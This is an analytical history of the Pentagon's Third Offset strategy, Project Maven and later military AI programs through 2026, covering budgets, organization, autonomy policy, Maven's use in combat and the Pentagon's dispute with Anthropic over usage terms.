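Work was stricter than the written policy on offense. He said that humans would always make offensive lethal decisions, and he did not think the United States would ever build a completely autonomous robot that used lethal force. The directive left that possibility open, subject to approval. Work was describing an intention that did not bind his successors, and he added that they would need to revisit the question in 30 years.

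His rule would also have been hard to apply to one of the Board's ten demonstrations, a minefield of "autonomous lethal" underwater vehicles, because a person could hardly approve each attack with so little radio contact underwater. The directive does not settle the matter, because it excludes mines.

Work expected authoritarian governments to prefer full automation because they do not trust their own people. He called this a hypothesis and supported it with the Soviet Union's plans for a fully automated battle network and a Russian general's prediction of robotic units that fight independently. If he was right, an opponent's machines could act while an American commander was still deciding. Work was betting that a person with good software would make better decisions than a fully automated system, and that the better decisions would outweigh the delay.

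### Money and organization

In December 2015 Work told his audience not to expect $30 billion for the third offset in the fiscal 2017 budget. He suggested $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations. The eventual request was $18 billion over five years. Sadler puts the first year's share at $3.6 billion, less than 1 percent of a $582.7 billion defense budget. Human-machine teaming, which Work put at the center of the strategy, was to get only about a sixth of the $18 billion, though other categories may also have included AI.

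The public figures for Third Offset spending came without a definition of what counted, and they are hard to reconcile. In the interview with Eliason, Work estimated that the Pentagon had put about $25 billion into new demonstrations and capabilities over fiscal years 2016 to 2018 alone. He may have been counting more programs than the other figures covered. The $25 billion was still a small part of a five-year defense program that he put at $3 trillion.

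Work steered the effort through the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel (ACDP), which he chaired with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking intelligence official, Stephanie O'Sullivan. According to Gentile and colleagues, every quarter it brought together 15 to 20 senior people, including representatives of the services and regional commands. It also supervised three "pathfinder" projects. One used AI to help analysts search satellite images for signs of North Korean missiles, another created a joint military and intelligence center for space operations, and the third was Project Maven, in 2017.

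A working group of colonels, lieutenant colonels and civilians of similar rank prepared the panel's business. They called it the Breakfast Club and met twice a month, on Wednesdays at 8:30 a.m., reportedly without breakfast or coffee. Ylli Bajraktari recalled that about a third of the members believed in the Third Offset at the start, a third were curious skeptics, and a third were there because someone had ordered them to attend.

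Work also wanted more wargames. He and General Paul Selva, who became vice chairman in 2015, took some wargaming money from the services and made them apply for it. Grant recipients had to put their preliminary findings in a shared classified archive, which held the results of more than 250 games by early 2017.

Three organizations developed the technology, including DARPA, which looked 20 or more years ahead, and the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looked for new uses for existing weapons that could be ready in five to ten years. The office adapted the Navy's SM-6 air-defense missile to sink ships as well, and worked on fast projectiles that ordinary artillery could fire at incoming missiles. Ash Carter had set up the office in 2012, before the Third Offset, but the initiative contributed to its growth. Its budget reportedly rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016.

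The Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) to reach companies that did not normally sell to it. Carter proposed it in a lecture at Stanford in April 2015, and it opened in Silicon Valley. It had trouble getting started. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing in February 2016, Representative James Langevin said its exact role was still unclear to him. That May, Carter replaced its director with Raj Shah, who came from a cybersecurity company, and gave him a budget and more freedom.

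Under Shah, DIUx took an average of 60 days to go from a request for proposals to a contract. One $1.5 million contract was for a pair of small drones for Navy SEALs. One drone would blow open a door and the other would fly in and map the room, so that a person would not have to enter first. This was a small part of what Work wanted. He had said that within ten years an uncrewed system should be the first thing through any breach. Gentile and colleagues judge that none of DIUx's projects amounted to the profound change that "Third Offset" implies. Shah did not claim otherwise, and thought the real value lay in showing the Pentagon that it could buy things differently.

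### The case against the strategy

Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, doubts that AI and autonomy are suitable for an offset, because China could get the same commercial technology.

Hasik also argues that China might gain more than the United States from autonomous precision weapons, because they would be most dangerous to forces that gather in one place, as American expeditions still do. If such weapons became generally available, "it could be the Chinese who wind up offsetting the Americans." He compares this to Britain's launch of HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, which made all other battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, and almost gave Germany hope of catching up. He suggests that a distant blockade of Chinese trade could impose heavy costs without any technological breakthrough.

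Work had conceded much of this before Hasik wrote. In December 2015 he said the United States "shouldn't count on a lasting advantage," because everyone would have access to commercial AI. He compared the situation to the 1920s and 1930s, when any major power could build tanks, aircraft and radios, but Germany gained an advantage by combining them in a new way of fighting. He did not mind "fast followers" as long as the United States was a fast leader. He believed American troops would start with an advantage because they were used to taking the initiative.

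This reply changes the strategy's goal. If the technology is available to everyone, the United States has to keep adopting it faster and organizing around it better than others do. The Pentagon had a poor record on speed. Sadler noted in 2016 that the F-35 was seven years behind schedule. Work said it drove him "crazy" when people reduced the Third Offset to AI and autonomy, because the point was new organizations and ways of fighting. Hasik answers that little seemed to have been done on either. The space operations center was a new organization, but Work had few other examples to offer.

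Several people told Gentile and colleagues that the armed services resisted because they expected to have to cut brigades, squadrons and ships to pay for new technology. Jim McCarthy, a retired naval officer who had worked on the Third Offset, said that the Navy accepted the need to modernize, but that maintaining its existing fleet and programs left little money for anything else unless it gave up some of its missions. Others hoped to outlast Work. In March 2015 Admiral James Winnefeld, then the vice chairman, told the ACDP that he had heard about the plan to wait him out and that it was a mistake.

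Selva recalled that Work thought the services cared too much about the size of their forces, but Work mostly avoided fighting them over it. He offered grants for wargames and experiments and expected participants to see for themselves what the new technology could do. This won over some skeptics, but it postponed deciding which ships or brigades the country would give up if the experiments succeeded.

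Work had anticipated Joe Wilson's worry that the initiative came too late to survive a change of president. Two months before the House hearing, he said that an offset strategy had to pass "from administration to administration." He planned to spend the coming year on the intellectual groundwork and as many demonstrations as possible, so that Congress would help keep the strategy going. For ground combat, he wanted to leave the next administration a set of options. The small projects would be cheap for the new president's team to continue, but also easy to cancel.

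## Project Maven and later military AI programs, 2017–2026

Work hoped that the ACDP's three demonstration projects would persuade doubters. Gentile and colleagues give little detail about the search of satellite images for North Korean missiles because the rest is classified. The space operations center, which also prepared to direct American satellites if they came under attack, continued after the experiment ended. Work called it the "first step in the third offset" in September 2016, and it became the National Space Defense Center in April 2017.

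Project Maven started last and became by far the best known. Work created it on 26 April 2017, less than three months before he left office, with a two-page memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). He told the team to quickly turn the Pentagon's "enormous volume of data" into usable intelligence and to add software to existing systems in 90-day sprints. The team reported directly to him every month, and he wanted its first update within five days.

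Work justified the order by citing "numerous studies" without naming them, and the memo does not mention the LRRDP or the Third Offset. Maven's link to the research plan is therefore not well documented, unlike its link to Work and his panel.

### Too much video

The military had bought drone cameras that recorded more footage than its analysts could watch, and nobody ever looked at most of the data. Allen (2017) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone recorded. Analysts counted cars and people on a screen and typed the totals into a spreadsheet or a PowerPoint slide.

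Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and where an occasional mistake would not cost lives. Counting cars in drone footage fit that advice. But as Allen pointed out, such footage can also help determine whether someone is a lawful target, and a mistake there could be fatal.

Maven's first users were fighting the Islamic State, which had nothing like China's missiles or air defenses. The project could therefore show whether the Pentagon could adopt commercial AI quickly, but not whether AI would offset the strengths of a major power.

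Maven began with six people, none of them an AI expert, and cost about $70 million. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed it, and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran it. Cukor wanted software that would recognize 38 classes of objects, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He hoped each analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

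A detector of this kind learns from labeled examples. A person looks at a frame of video, draws a box around each truck and labels it "truck." The software makes a guess about the same frame. A training program measures the difference between the guess and the label, then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the software to reduce the error. It repeats this over many thousands of images. Developers then test the detector on labeled images kept out of training, because software can do well on its training images and still fail to recognize trucks in new ones.

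Maven's labelers marked more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. The team needed that many because a truck seen from high overhead looks very different from the same truck seen from a low angle through a poorer camera. The Pentagon's ordinary computers were practically useless for the training, so the team had to build its own clusters of graphics processors.

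In early December 2017, analysts in the Middle East began using the software on video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the software drew a box around each object, classified it and tracked it across the screen. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then placed the object on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand. When the software got something wrong, the analyst corrected it.

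After a few days, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. Just over a week into the trial, the figure was around 80 percent. The team had updated the software six times in about eight days because the local landscape had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training video, as well as some animals that the video didn't include.

These figures come from the officials running the project, and they do not include how many objects the software missed, which an analyst would need to know. If a day's footage contains 1,000 vehicles and the software draws 500 boxes, 400 of them around real vehicles, then 80 percent of its boxes are correct but it has missed 600 vehicles. Better accuracy also does not prove that analysts were reviewing two or three times as much video.

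Project Maven went from funding to use in combat in about six months, whereas most defense programs take years.

### The Google protest

Google was one of Maven's early partners. In the spring of 2018, several thousand of its employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in "the business of war." Google decided not to renew its contract, reportedly worth about $9 million. Palantir, a data-analysis company eager for military work, then became the project's main industry partner.

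Gentile and colleagues call Google's withdrawal a blow to the Pentagon's reliance on commercial technology. It also exposed a gap in the strategy. DIUx had set out to attract technology firms with faster contracts and less paperwork, but Google already had a contract, and its employees objected to the purpose of the work rather than the procurement process.

The damage was limited because the Pentagon kept its access to the technology and soon replaced the supplier it had lost. It had learned that it could use commercial AI only on terms that the companies, and sometimes their staff, would accept.

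### The end of the Third Offset as a label

Work left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, was a former Boeing executive who preferred routine management to disruption and chaired the ACDP only once. The panel last met in June or July 2018, and the Breakfast Club also ended. The new Secretary of Defense, James Mattis, did not object to the ideas. But he considered the Third Offset a method of getting new capabilities, on which someone could later build a strategy, and told General Selva that it was not a strategy itself.

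Many of the ideas reappeared in Mattis's National Defense Strategy of January 2018. Its public summary said that "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism," was now the country's main security concern, and it listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. It also called China a strategic competitor, a label Work had struggled to get the Obama White House to accept.

Gentile and colleagues found no set of capabilities that had offset those of China and Russia, and thought it too early to say whether one would emerge. But they considered the Third Offset a success in shaping the 2018 strategy and in bringing the Pentagon closer to Silicon Valley. The Pentagon's decision in August 2018 to make DIUx permanent and drop "Experimental" from its name supports the last point, though the Google protest is evidence against it.

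The favorable half of this verdict relies heavily on interviews with people who had worked on the Third Offset and had reason to think well of it. Work himself regards the 2018 strategy as essentially the Third Offset. Elbridge Colby is the most useful witness because he helped write the strategy for the next administration and had less reason to flatter Work. He said the Pentagon "could not have had" the strategy without the Third Offset. But Donald Trump had campaigned on confronting China, and Gentile and colleagues concede that they cannot prove a direct link and that the shift might have happened anyway.

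Selva worried that a later secretary could discard the ideas because they were written into a strategy but not built into the institution. Rivalry with China, at least, remained at the center of the 2022 strategy under the next president.

### Later programs and their origins

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to spread AI across the armed forces. Kathryn Harris, a participant who had been Hagel's special assistant, linked it to the Third Offset, telling the RAND researchers that one could "draw a direct line" from the ACDP to the center. She believed the idea grew out of conversations after the panel briefed Patrick Shanahan on Maven at the only meeting he chaired. Jack Shanahan moved from Maven to become the center's first director, which makes her account more plausible but does not show why the Pentagon created the center.

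In December 2021 the deputy secretary ordered the Joint AI Center to merge with three other offices (DoD Inspector General, 2024). The merger created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which began work in February 2022. The new office certainly descends from the Joint AI Center, but its link to the Third Offset depends on Harris's account.

The office at first reported directly to the deputy secretary, as Maven had. In August 2025 the Pentagon made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The stated purpose was to speed up AI adoption. The move also put a layer of management between the office and the deputy secretary, although Work had thought that such change had to be led from the top.

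Replicator, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023, resembles the Third Offset but did not necessarily grow out of it. Hicks wanted thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. By the deadline the Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds, and it handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Work and Brimley had predicted in 2014 that numbers would matter again and that uncrewed systems would supply them. But Hicks could have reached the same conclusion from the war in Ukraine, where both sides were using huge numbers of cheap drones.

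The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters. Prototypes from two companies flew in 2025. The idea closely matches what Work called human-machine combat teaming. Frank Kendall, who had overseen the LRRDP, promoted the aircraft as Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025 and may have carried the idea from one job to the other. Air dominance was one of the LRRDP's five study areas, but the study's recommendations are secret, so the public evidence does not show whether it led to the aircraft.

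### Maven in the Iran war

Maven has grown from a tool for detecting objects in video into a system for planning attacks. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how Maven's main software works. Allen, who had since worked at the Joint AI Center, co-wrote the guide.

The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. In 2024, the American command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Detection software marks a possible target with a yellow box, and an analyst checks the label. A user can select the target and compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the attack and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this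 process had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving data between them by hand.

Palantir later added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to Maven. Analysts can use them to ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns in thousands of detections, or generate possible courses of action. The system's language model was Claude, made by Anthropic. News organizations reported that American forces used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began at the end of February 2026.

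CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

The number of targets struck does not measure how many strikes hit what the planners thought they were hitting, or how many would have happened without Maven. Accuracy was a known weakness of the software, which in earlier tests identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

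The evidence that Maven saves labor is better. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied exercises in which the same corps used the system with about 20 people in its targeting cell. They matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, but the difference in staffing is about a hundredfold, so the savings could be much smaller in war and still be large.

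Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with its own place in the budget, by the end of that fiscal year. Allies are buying it too. Poland signed a contract in November, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026).

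Meanwhile, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which supplied the language model, Claude. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted the terms to allow "any lawful use," and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic went to court.

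Anthropic itself objected this time, whereas in 2018 the objections had come from Google's employees. The Pentagon was also more vulnerable, because Claude was the only model of its kind built into the system. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, promised that the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded" on one model. The Pentagon has since made agreements with OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, which had left Maven eight years earlier.

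In 2015 Work said that humans would always make offensive lethal decisions. By 2026 the Pentagon would not let a supplier write a similar limit into a contract. The refusal does not mean that the Pentagon planned to let machines make those decisions, but it shows that Work's assurance did little to bind his successors.

### Measured against the list of 2015

Maven most clearly fulfills the priority of human-machine collaboration, since the software ranks the options and a person chooses. It also does much of what Work wanted from learning systems, which were supposed to flag activity that analysts would otherwise miss. Combat teaming has progressed from pairing helicopters with drones to prototyping uncrewed jets. Assisted human operations, which include wearable displays and exoskeletons, have no comparable flagship program.

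Work's remaining priority was semi-autonomous weapons that keep working under electronic and cyber attack, and he wanted a learning network to connect everything. The Iran figures are weak evidence about either, because Iran could not attack American networks as China could. Six days into the war, in ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*, Kendall made the broader point that it was the wrong war to learn from for a fight with China. The Pentagon's current plan to link all the services' sensors, commanders and weapons is also unfinished. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the plan still lacked a guiding framework and a way to track progress.

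Kendall now goes further than Work, who favored a person helped by good software. In 2026 he published *Lethal Autonomy: The Future of Warfare Whether We Like It or Not*, and he warned in the Washington Examiner's *Unmanned tanks, planes, battleships, and more* that the United States could be left behind without a major transformation of its forces. That July, comparing machines with human operators, he said, "Let the AI do it" (quoted in Stassis 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*).

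### Who checks the software

The Defense Science Board concluded in 2016 that better design, testing and oversight mattered far more than any single autonomy program. The Pentagon calls its version of that work Responsible AI. It covers the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems from design to use, and the Chief Digital and AI Office oversees it. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy that prioritized speed and called for an "AI first" fighting force. According to GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), the strategy also redefined Responsible AI to require models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon and Anthropic had split over this issue.

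The Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI by February 2026, but its AI oversight office had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The services and agencies do much of the work themselves, and these numbers suggest that few people at the center are checking whether it gets done, though they do not show that any particular system is unsafe. The council meant to coordinate this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.
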